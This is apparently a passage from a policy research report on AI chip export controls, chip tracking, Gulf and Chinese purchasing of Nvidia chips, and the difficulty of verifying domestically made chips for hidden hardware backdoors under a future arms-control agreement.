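| Owning data centres | Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on a planned 5-gigawatt campus | Several projects by the state-backed company Humain |
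| Investing in chip companies | Stakes in GlobalFoundries and Cerebras | Commitments to AMD and Groq projects |
| Designing AI chips | No large cluster relies on a domestic design | No large cluster relies on a domestic design |
| Fabricating AI chips | Talks with TSMC and Samsung | Ambitions at the state-backed company Alat |

**Data centres.** The United States and the UAE unveiled the Abu Dhabi data-centre campus during President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, as part of a new technology partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the consortium behind it. The first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

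Saudi Arabia set up Humain in the same month. In October 2026, Humain agreed with Nvidia to install about 27,000 GPUs and develop up to 84 megawatts (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At the same ratio, Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would power about 320,000 chips. If they were all B300s, they would have the computing power of about 800,000 H100s, nearly as much as all Chinese-made AI chips in existence at the end of 2025.

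Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala has long owned most of GlobalFoundries, a large chip manufacturer with factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore but none in the UAE. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018, so it can't make leading AI chips. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 invested in Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips the size of a whole wafer, and accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. The US government reviewed G42's investment on national-security grounds and cleared it in 2025.

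A shareholder can influence a chip company's strategy but doesn't get the company's signing keys. Cerebras also needs American permission to export its controlled chips, whoever owns its shares. MGX, the AI investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, has put most of its money into AI developers and data centres.

Humain has spread its orders across several companies. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm among Humain's partners, along with the cloud companies Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. AMD and Humain announced a joint investment of up to $10 billion, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse*. AMD's MI355X chips are already running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Qualcomm agreed in 2025 to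 supply 200 megawatts of its own AI chips, and Groq, which specialises in chips for running trained models, received a $1.5 billion Saudi commitment.

These companies are all American. Buying from several of them protects Humain if Nvidia raises its prices or can't deliver, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool doesn't cover AMD's chips. But the same export law covers them all, so a buyer still has to meet the US government's conditions whichever of them it chooses.

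The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that TSMC and Samsung had discussed building factories in the UAE, in projects that could cost more than $100 billion. The obstacles included a shortage of engineers, the huge amounts of purified water that chip factories need, and American worries that technology might leak to China. In Saudi Arabia, Alat has a mandate to spend $100 billion on electronics and other industry by 2030, with semiconductors among its priorities.

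A TSMC factory in Abu Dhabi would give the UAE some influence over chip supply, but none over what Nvidia's chips report. A chip designed in the Gulf would matter more for verification that relies on the chip's own features, even if it were made in Taiwan.

### What Washington asked for in return

American permission came in stages, and the conditions changed. G42 accepted the first conditions before any of the large deals, removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments in the run-up to a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024. In May 2024, Alat's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company would withdraw its money from China if Washington asked.

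| Date | Decision | Chips | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Licences for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | The equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s | Safeguards in each licence |
| November 2025 | Authorisation for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Licence-free exports to the UAE's government and approved companies | No limit for G42 | Approved status; G42 to "become American" within nine months |

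The November authorisation followed Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to the White House. If each GB300 counts as one B300, 35,000 of them are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's data centre at Horinger. On the same day Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the authorisation covered only a small part of the planned purchase.

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, its cloud business Core42 and American firms such as Amazon and xAI. According to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, the department's reasons included the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, decades of cooperation against Iran's allies, and Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States.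 The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward for the help during the strikes.

Under the exemption, Washington can no longer add conditions to each shipment or refuse the next one, as it could with licences. Its main sanction against G42 is now to remove the company from the approved list, which is a much bigger diplomatic step. The Chip Security Act's location requirements, if they become law, should still apply to these exports.

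Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, writes that G42 can buy without limits but has nine months, until about April 2027, to "become American". This condition goes further than any reporting rule. If it puts G42 under American jurisdiction, Washington could give orders to the operator of the chips as well as to their designer. Few other governments would let a foreign power have that power over their national AI champion.

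These conditions mostly bind companies. They require an operator to report, guard its buildings and screen its customers, and none of them depends on a chip that signs a usage log or stops when a licence expires. Nvidia's November 2026 policy would add location monitoring if Core42 and Humain count as neoclouds under it. Twelve days before Nvidia announced the policy, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that the company would probably pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks in the Gulf.

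Customer screening matters most in the Gulf, because companies there intend to rent out much of their computing capacity. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export industry. Mattone cites critics who fear that some of that computing power could be rented to Beijing. Outsiders can't easily check who rents it. For example, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest deal with Nvidia are for an American customer that neither company has named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

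### Huawei's offers

The Gulf deals are limited evidence of buyers' willingness to accept conditions, because Huawei had not offered a comparable product. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about its older Ascend 910B, offering quantities in the low thousands, but had not completed any sales. Huawei also offered remote access to more advanced systems in China.

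A 910B has about a third of an H100's capacity, according to its published specifications, so an order of 3,000 would equal about 1,000 H100s. That is a little over 1% of what Washington authorised for the Gulf that November. Emirati buyers reportedly showed no interest. They were comparing a few thousand older chips with tens of thousands of Nvidia's latest ones, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would do if the two offers were close.

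Malaysia came closer to a deal. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI project, but withdrew the remarks a day later. Malaysia's trade ministry described the project as a private initiative, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips there.

The week before, on 13 May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned companies that buying or using Huawei's Ascend chips without permission might break American law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology in breach of export controls. The bureau first said this applied "anywhere in the world", but soon removed the phrase from its announcement. China's commerce ministry objected and threatened legal action against anyone who helped to enforce the policy.

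The warning gives Washington some power over Chinese chips abroad, since it can threaten a Malaysian company, for example, with penalties for using an Ascend. But unlike with Nvidia's chips, it has no control over the chip itself. If the threat fails and the sale goes ahead, Washington's opposition does nothing to help American verification.

Huawei's shortage of chips has probably protected American suppliers more than the warning has. If Humain's 600,000 chips were all B300s, the order would provide about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei could supply by exporting all of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026.

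Some buyers still want technology from both the United States and China. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, an American-led AI initiative, and WAICO, a rival Chinese-led organisation, because it needs both countries' technology and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports that Kazakhstan is the only country in both, and that Washington has signalled it may not be able to stay in both for long. The largest cluster Kazakhstan has announced so far will use Nvidia chips.

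### How both cases compare with full domestic production

Neither Russia nor the Gulf states have both a domestic designer that approves the chips' firmware and enough production to use the chips at scale. That combination makes Huawei's chips hard to verify.

| Chips | Who approves the firmware? | What can a foreign supplier withhold? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascends | Huawei | Memory and manufacturing tools |
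| Russia's Elbrus processors | MCST | The finished chips |
| Nvidia chips in Russia | Nvidia | New chips, spare parts and updates |
| Nvidia and AMD chips in the Gulf | The American designers | New chips, spare parts and updates |

MCST's experience shows that control over a chip's design is of little use without control over its supply. The Russian company has always decided what firmware its Elbrus chips run, but for four years after TSMC's decision to stop supplying it, it could not get new ones. Its new supplier could cut it off in the same way. If that supplier is Chinese, Beijing could ask for inspections or restrictions in return for continued supply, whereas Washington has already used up its influence by cutting Russia off.

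Russia is a poor guide to what a richer or better-connected state could do. It was fighting a war, faced sanctions from nearly every country with advanced chip technology, and began with factories that were decades out of date. India or South Korea would face few of these problems. Russia's failure to make AI chips also doesn't show that it would accept verification. A state with a few thousand smuggled GPUs has little to offer in an agreement and a strong reason to hide where it got them.

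The Gulf shows that rich states will accept close foreign oversight in exchange for the best chips, at least from an ally that also helps to defend them. That defence relationship makes the bargain hard to generalise. Washington justified its July 2026 concession mainly by the war with Iran, and the UAE had security reasons to stay close to the United States regardless of what Huawei was selling. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Nvidia deals rest on existing agreements between governments.

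China has no such patron and already has a domestic supplier, so the terms G42 accepted don't show what Beijing would accept. They better indicate what buyers such as Malaysia and Kazakhstan would accept, which have neither their own chips nor a close alliance with Washington. Those buyers will have a real choice of supplier only when Huawei has chips to spare, and in late 2026 it could not meet demand in China.

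## Do export controls and chip tracking push states to make their own chips?

Critics of American chip policy argue that it creates competitors to American chipmakers. A country that can't buy foreign AI chips, or can buy only chips that a foreign government can track, has a reason to make its own. If the critics are right, each new effort to enforce export controls through hardware reduces the share of the world's chips that such enforcement can reach.

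China is the best test case because it has faced both sales bans and the prospect of chip tracking, and it has an industry that can respond. The evidence that bans speed up domestic production is much stronger than the evidence that tracking does, though people often treat the two as a single cause.

### Chinese policy before the 2022 controls

China wanted its own chips well before October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole country. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, prioritized semiconductors. Huawei unveiled its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before Washington put the company on a trade blacklist.

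American restrictions then made the policy more urgent. Chinese chipmakers have rushed to become self-sufficient since 2019, when the United States cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The controls therefore didn't create China's AI chip industry, but they may have sped up its growth.

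Nvidia responded to the 2022 controls by designing weaker chips for China. It launched the H20 in 2023, lost permission to sell it in April 2025 and regained permission that July, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Chinese companies that had planned to use the H20 learned that the US government could block sales of even a chip designed to comply with its rules.

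### The dispute over the H20

The H20's return to China went badly from the start. On 15 July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the chip was only America's "fourth best" and that the US wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In China, talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that Beijing directed three agencies to find ways to move companies off the H20.

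Chinese officials were also becoming more suspicious of tracking. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips to control devices remotely. It suggested using domestic chips for the most confidential positions. Later that week, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring location verification for advanced AI chips.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20 chip. According to the official account in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited calls by some American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It named no specific flaw in the H20 in the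 statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as monitoring tools, but opposes hardwired kill switches because it says they would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

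Beijing had grounds for concern even if the denial was true, because it covered only what the H20 contained in 2025. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it could add a location check in a later update, and Congress could require it to.

### Beijing's purchasing rules

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Nvidia faced no formal security review at that point. But within two weeks Beijing was discouraging purchases. Few of its instructions were public, so the evidence comes mainly from journalists' unnamed sources. The table draws on two Bloomberg Government reports, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) and *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), and a list from the monitoring group Global Trade Alert (2025). The July 2026 entry comes from The Information, as cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China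 withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

| Date | Reported Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Notices discouraging use of the H20, especially in government and national-security work |
| September 2025 | Order to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI, and to cancel orders for it |
| November 2025 | Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres |
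| January 2026 | Restrictions on buying the H200 |
| May 2026 | Restrictions on importing the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming chip |
| July 2026 | Permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with Chinese chips preferred for inference |

By September 2025, Chinese officials had more confidence in domestic chips. Gizmodo's *China Just Fired Its Latest Shot in the Chip Wars*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they talked to Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu and concluded that Chinese processors matched or beat the weakened Nvidia chips that American rules allowed. An industry insider told the Financial Times that the "top-level consensus" was now that domestic supply would meet demand.

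### The H200

President Trump then said on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take a 25% fee, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, by McGuire's figures.

The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption that the bureau would deny a licence with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an exporter has to certify that:

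- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment

The bureau's summary of the conditions does not list a requirement that chips report their location. Records from a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, also pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

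Beijing restricted H200 sales to China more tightly than Washington did. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. The Information reported that month that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than a quarter of the number covered by the American licences. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

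Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. Because an H200 counts as about one H100, a stockpile of that size would have roughly two-thirds of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 output. But Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would cover only 80,000 H200s at about $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or the sources overstated the stockpile.

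AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### The case that controls cause substitution

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market and had been "competing just fine" until the controls pushed it out. The research and brokerage firm Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share had dropped to about 40% in 2025, roughly level with Huawei's.

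Bans can help domestic chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. A Chinese data centre that would have preferred Nvidia buys Ascend chips instead and helps pay for the next generation of them. Bans also make American supply unreliable, even when sales are legal. A company that adapts its software to a chip needs to be able to buy that chip for years, but Washington changed the H20's status twice in four months. A Chinese technology executive told the Financial Times that people had once hoped Nvidia would return if politics improved, but "now it's all hands on deck to build the domestic system."

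Nvidia similarly argues that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The company gains from looser rules, so its warnings are weak evidence on their own. The executive's account is more useful because it describes a change in Chinese plans, though it comes from one anonymous person.

Huang's 95% figure is also a market share, and Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. To show that the controls are self-defeating, the critics need evidence that China makes more or better chips than it would have without the controls.

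### The reply

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations just after the H200 announcement, argues that supply, not demand, limits Chinese chip output. Huawei already can't meet demand, so taking Nvidia off the market doesn't let Huawei sell more chips this year. To make more, it would need more memory and better factories, which American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment restrict. McGuire estimates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

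Export controls therefore have opposing effects on Huawei's production of Ascend chips. Banning the sale of finished chips increases demand for Ascends, while banning the sale of equipment and memory makes them harder to produce. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept ordering processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung, and might well have made more Ascends than it does now, all equally beyond the reach of American verification schemes.

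Supply and demand are harder to separate over a decade. Chinese companies are building memory and processor factories now because they expect customers, and a guaranteed home market makes that investment safer. McGuire's argument is strong for output up to about 2028 but applies less to the 2030s.

Others expect China to replace foreign chip technology with its own whatever Washington does. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said in June 2026 that China's strategy was unlikely to change "regardless of whether Nvidia can sell its chips in China". In December 2025, Beijing reportedly told chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment, which could force them to pass up foreign tools that the controls still allow them to buy.

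China's response to the H200 counts against McGuire's explanation of why it refused the H20. He called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, because any American chip would help a country so short of computing power. He thought it much less likely that Beijing had underestimated its own shortage. If he was right, Beijing should have welcomed the better H200, but it restricted purchases within weeks and still had not approved large imports ten months later.

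Beijing could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which it had also asked Washington to release. But waiting was expensive. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. The alternative McGuire dismissed now looks more plausible. In September 2025, officials expected domestic supply to be enough, and the July 2026 permission to buy some H200s for training looks like a partial correction.

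### Separating bans from tracking

Chip tracking can't have caused most of the shift to domestic chips. Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba began designing AI chips years before Shavit's 2023 plan for monitoring chips and the Chip Security Act of 2025. As of December 2026, no American law required location verification for exported AI chips, so any effect of tracking so far must come from the expectation of it.

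Beijing's purchasing rules are also hard to explain by a fear of tracking. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to stay below the American control thresholds, so a tracking requirement limited to controlled chips would probably not have covered it, but Beijing blocked it too. The July 2026 guidance allowed H200s for training and favoured Chinese chips for inference. A government that mainly feared surveillance or remote shutdown would be unlikely to train its most important models on the chips it suspected. The rules fit better with an effort to create customers for Huawei by protecting the inference market, where Chinese chips already work well.

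Beijing was willing to restrict an American chipmaker on security grounds before location checks became an issue. In May 2023 the same Chinese regulator failed the memory maker Micron's products in a cybersecurity review, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them, although nobody had proposed tracking memory chips.

Some evidence points to a real security worry. The August 2025 notices against using the H20 were strongest for government and national-security work, where a hidden shut-off would do the most harm. Tracking proposals may have strengthened the case for removing American chips from those systems, although the Ministry of State Security had its own reasons for wanting them removed.

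Private buyers show little sign of distrust. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Their demand suggests the pressure to switch to domestic chips comes mainly from the government.

Russia and the Gulf states help a little to separate the effect of bans from the effect of monitoring. Bans gave Russia a motive to make its own AI chips, but it lacked the means. In the Gulf, monitoring without a ban led to no visible move to domestic chips, though buyers there had no comparable alternative to American chips.

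Better evidence may come soon from two natural experiments:

- **Nvidia against AMD.** Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement covers overseas neoclouds, while AMD's chips fall under the same export law without that tool. If neoclouds move their orders to AMD after the requirement starts, and prices and delivery times have not changed, tracking is a likely reason.
- **The same chip before and after a legal duty.** If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, researchers could compare China's import approvals for a given Nvidia model before and after the duty begins. The result would be hard to read if Washington changed its sales policy at the same time.

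### Could tracking lead to more sales?

Supporters of tracking can argue that if the US government could see that exported chips stayed with approved users, it could approve more exports. Buyers with a steady supply would then have less reason to develop their own chips. RAND's 2024 working paper covers part of this idea in its search for technical ways to exempt chips from export controls.

The argument works best where the US government trusts the buyer but fears resale. If a Malaysian cloud company can show that its chips never left Kuala Lumpur, it removes the main objection to selling it more. The argument is weaker for China, because there the objection is to the buyer. McGuire opposes H200 sales to China because they would help Chinese developers catch up with American ones, and an H200 in Alibaba's own data centre would do that even if it passed every location check.

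Washington approved the H200 without requiring tracking. Kessler justified the decision by saying sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, so a looser American policy would have added to the chips piled up in Hong Kong. More sales also did not weaken the Chinese government's motive to replace American chips. Chinese restrictions multiplied in the year after July 2025, as American ones loosened.

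### How much each cause explains

American bans caused most of Nvidia's decline in China up to July 2025 by keeping out its best chips and, briefly, its weaker ones. After that, Beijing's own limits caused most of the loss in sales that Washington would have allowed. The earlier bans probably influenced those limits by convincing Chinese officials that American supply could be cut off again. Chip tracking gave China's regulator a public reason to act against Nvidia's H20 and may have affected purchases for sensitive government systems, but nothing suggests that it increased the number of chips China makes.

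The largest uncertainty is what Beijing would have done if the 2022 controls had never existed. It might have let Nvidia keep most of the market while Huawei improved slowly, or it might have forced Nvidia out once Ascends were good enough, as its policy since 2014 suggests. No other country resembles China closely enough to settle this. Outsiders also cannot tell how sincere the backdoor complaint was, since Beijing could have summoned Nvidia either to help Huawei or because it feared sabotage.

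Giving up on tracking would therefore do little to keep China using American chips. Tracking is more likely to drive buyers away from American chips in countries such as Malaysia and Kazakhstan, whose governments are not committed to replacing them. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a data centre operator there might choose its Ascend chips just to avoid being monitored.

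## Can a verifier trust chips that the inspected state made itself?

American officials can ignore Huawei's chips when they enforce export controls. But if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit large training runs, American inspectors would have to check data centres full of chips that a Chinese company designed and that Chinese factories increasingly make.

Inspectors could not rely on what the inspected state's own chips report about themselves. They could open a sample of chips and compare them with a disclosed design, which researchers have done successfully on small test chips. A backdoor that the designer planned from the start is much harder to find this way, because the chip would match the disclosed design.

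### When the whole supply chain is suspect

Research on chip security usually assumes that someone involved in making the chip is honest. Typically this is the company that designs the chip, which sends the layout to a factory abroad and worries that someone there will change it. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the original layout contains no backdoors. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, make the same assumption and also limit what the attacker can change, because they see no practical defence against an attacker who can change anything.

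The hardest case for a verifier is one in which the designer plans a hidden function, the factory builds it, the operator uses it and the government orders them all to keep it secret. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score the severity of threats in which adversaries at different stages work together. Such collusion removes the checks that companies in the supply chain normally make on each other. For example, a designer normally tests the chips the factory sends back and has good reason to object to unexpected circuits.

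Domestic fabrication also means that a verifier may have no outside company to consult about a chip's design. TSMC made many of the dies in Huawei's 910C from layout files, so a company outside Beijing's control has had access to that layout. When SMIC makes the dies, the files don't need to leave China.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Trusting an attestation requires trusting the chipmaker. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that an attestation's signature traces back to the manufacturer's root of trust, the built-in keys and code on which the other protections depend.

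Suppose an American inspector receives a valid signature from an Ascend chip in Inner Mongolia. The signature shows that the signer holds a key that Huawei vouched for. If Huawei is also under suspicion, everything a verifier normally takes on the maker's word is in doubt, including whether the key is secret and whether the firmware does what Huawei claims. The circuits might also do something that no firmware measurement would reveal.

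Even the measurement is doubtful, because firmware performs it. Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware might hide that it is malicious, so a verifier may have to scan the memory that holds the first code a chip runs. The expected fingerprint is also a problem, because it normally comes from the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could produce it together by simulating a compliant start-up on a machine they both trust.

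Buyers of Western chips face a milder version of this dependence. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025), an industry body for cloud software, notes that confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors ties attestation to the vendor, and asks whether customers could separate part of the root of trust from the vendor. Intel is also not alone in leaving out physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers build protected environments of this kind to resist software attacks.

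A signature from a domestic chip still has some value. If a private Chinese company broke the rules without Huawei's help, firmware that reports accurately could expose it. But the inspector can't use the signature to rule out a violation that Beijing organised.

### Opening the design and the chip

Baker and colleagues outline a four-step remedy. They give no cost estimate but warn that the whole process may be slow, difficult and expensive.

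| Step | Main cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the design | Trade secrets | How to show a rival the design in confidence without a machine that both sides already trust |
| Check that sampled chips match it | Destroyed chips, microscopes and laboratory time | How to match a scanned layout reliably to the code that describes the circuits |
| Search the design for hidden functions | Long work by scarce experts | How to rule out a backdoor in a complex chip |
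| Replace or revoke the maker's keys | New keys and firmware, and possibly new chips | How to be sure that the hardware obeys the change |

Disclosing chip designs would hurt both sides. China would presumably demand Nvidia's designs in return for Huawei's, and Nvidia's are more valuable. Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it looks, because much of the leading AI chip technology has reportedly already been stolen. The parties could also limit disclosure to the security module, or build the module from open-source parts. The verifier would then have to confirm that the module isn't a decoy and that the rest of the chip actually depends on it.

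To check a sampled chip, a laboratory strips away its layers one at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. Engineers compare the pictures with the disclosed layout, then check that the layout matches the logical design. Chip companies already use these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To scan them all at the same time, the laboratory could take 100 copies of the chip and strip each one down to a different layer. It could also use microscopes with many beams. Both methods save time by using more equipment, and the first destroys more chips. Scanning only the security module would be cheaper, but the laboratory would learn nothing about the rest of the chip.

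Engineers could instead re-run the software that turned the circuit description into a layout. But running it on a single modern design can require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce exactly the same layout twice.

### How well scanning works

The main public test, by Puschner and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, used design files and finished chips from four manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so a colleague altered the design files, and the others looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing where they were.

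Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip. The method raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, about one in 3,000.

That is a good rate for a small chip, but AI chips are much larger. At the transistor density of SMIC's best process, one 400 mm² die of Huawei's Ascend 950 could hold up to 45 billion transistors. If those transistors formed a billion cells, the same error rate would produce over 300,000 false alarms. A security module with 100,000 cells would produce about 33, which experts could examine by hand.

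In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the Bochum images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Their improved method found every planted change, including the three the first team had missed. But in each of the four generations, they also found pairs of cells that do different things but look almost or exactly alike. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, so one cell gives a 1 where the other gives a 0.

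Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor using only swaps between look-alike cells. It bypassed the processor's privilege checks, and an inspection like the Bochum one would not have detected it. The 28-nanometre cells were the hardest to tell apart, and the researchers expect finer processes to make this harder. Huawei's AI processors use much finer ones. Sharper pictures alone wouldn't help where the visible shapes are the same. Some techniques can detect differences in how the silicon itself was treated, but they are expensive to apply across a whole die.

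Designers can avoid the look-alikes. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An agreement could require this of any security module, and the verifier could check compliance because the disclosed design lists every cell. If the factory then swapped in a forbidden cell, that cell would look different from the one in the design.

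### Looking for a backdoor in the design itself

A perfect match between a chip and its design shows only that the factory followed the design. Ordinary testing may not reveal a hidden function in the design itself, because the function can depend on a trigger so rare that no realistic set of tests would produce it.

Formal verification would give stronger evidence. Engineers specify exactly what a circuit should do, then prove mathematically that it does this in every possible case. Baker and colleagues say this is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex designs, so they recommend it for narrow ones, along with attempts by outside experts to break the design. In July 2025 they expected progress in AI to reduce the labour. AI systems have since become much better at mathematical proof, so formal verification may already be easier than they described. The two sides would still have to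 agree on what to prove, because a proof that a module signs logs correctly doesn't show that it never leaks its key.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* suggests that even an honest design is hard to secure. Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to protect chip layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three expert attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. Those designers were trying to prevent backdoors, but in the hardest case for a verifier, the chip's own designers may want to include one.

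A dishonest designer could also understate a chip's speed. If a chip were secretly 20% faster than its specification, compute accounting would miss the extra capacity. An understated speed is easier to catch than a hidden function. Inspectors could compare the chip's performance with that of a chip they know, or measure its clock speed and count its calculating units in a scan.

### Taking the keys away from the maker

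Even after a chip passes inspection, its maker still has authority over it. Both sides would need to watch new private keys being created to make sure nobody keeps a copy. They would also have to revoke the key the maker uses to approve firmware, or the maker could replace the inspected firmware the next day.

The verifier can't skip the scan by replacing a chip's keys, although cancelling keys is routine in cryptography. Manufacturers often burn a chip's startup code into memory that can't be rewritten. If that code ignored the cancellation or accepted a second, hidden key, replacing the keys would achieve nothing.

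The approved firmware also has to stay in place between inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that increases whenever the chip runs without that firmware, or challenges sent at random times that require a fast reply.

A flaw in the silicon of existing chips may be fixable only by replacing them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910Cs by March 2026. Matching their arithmetic capacity would take about 1.4 million of the weaker 950s, nearly as many chips as Huawei is likely to make in all of 2026. This makes it attractive to put the security in a separate component.

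### A component that both sides trust

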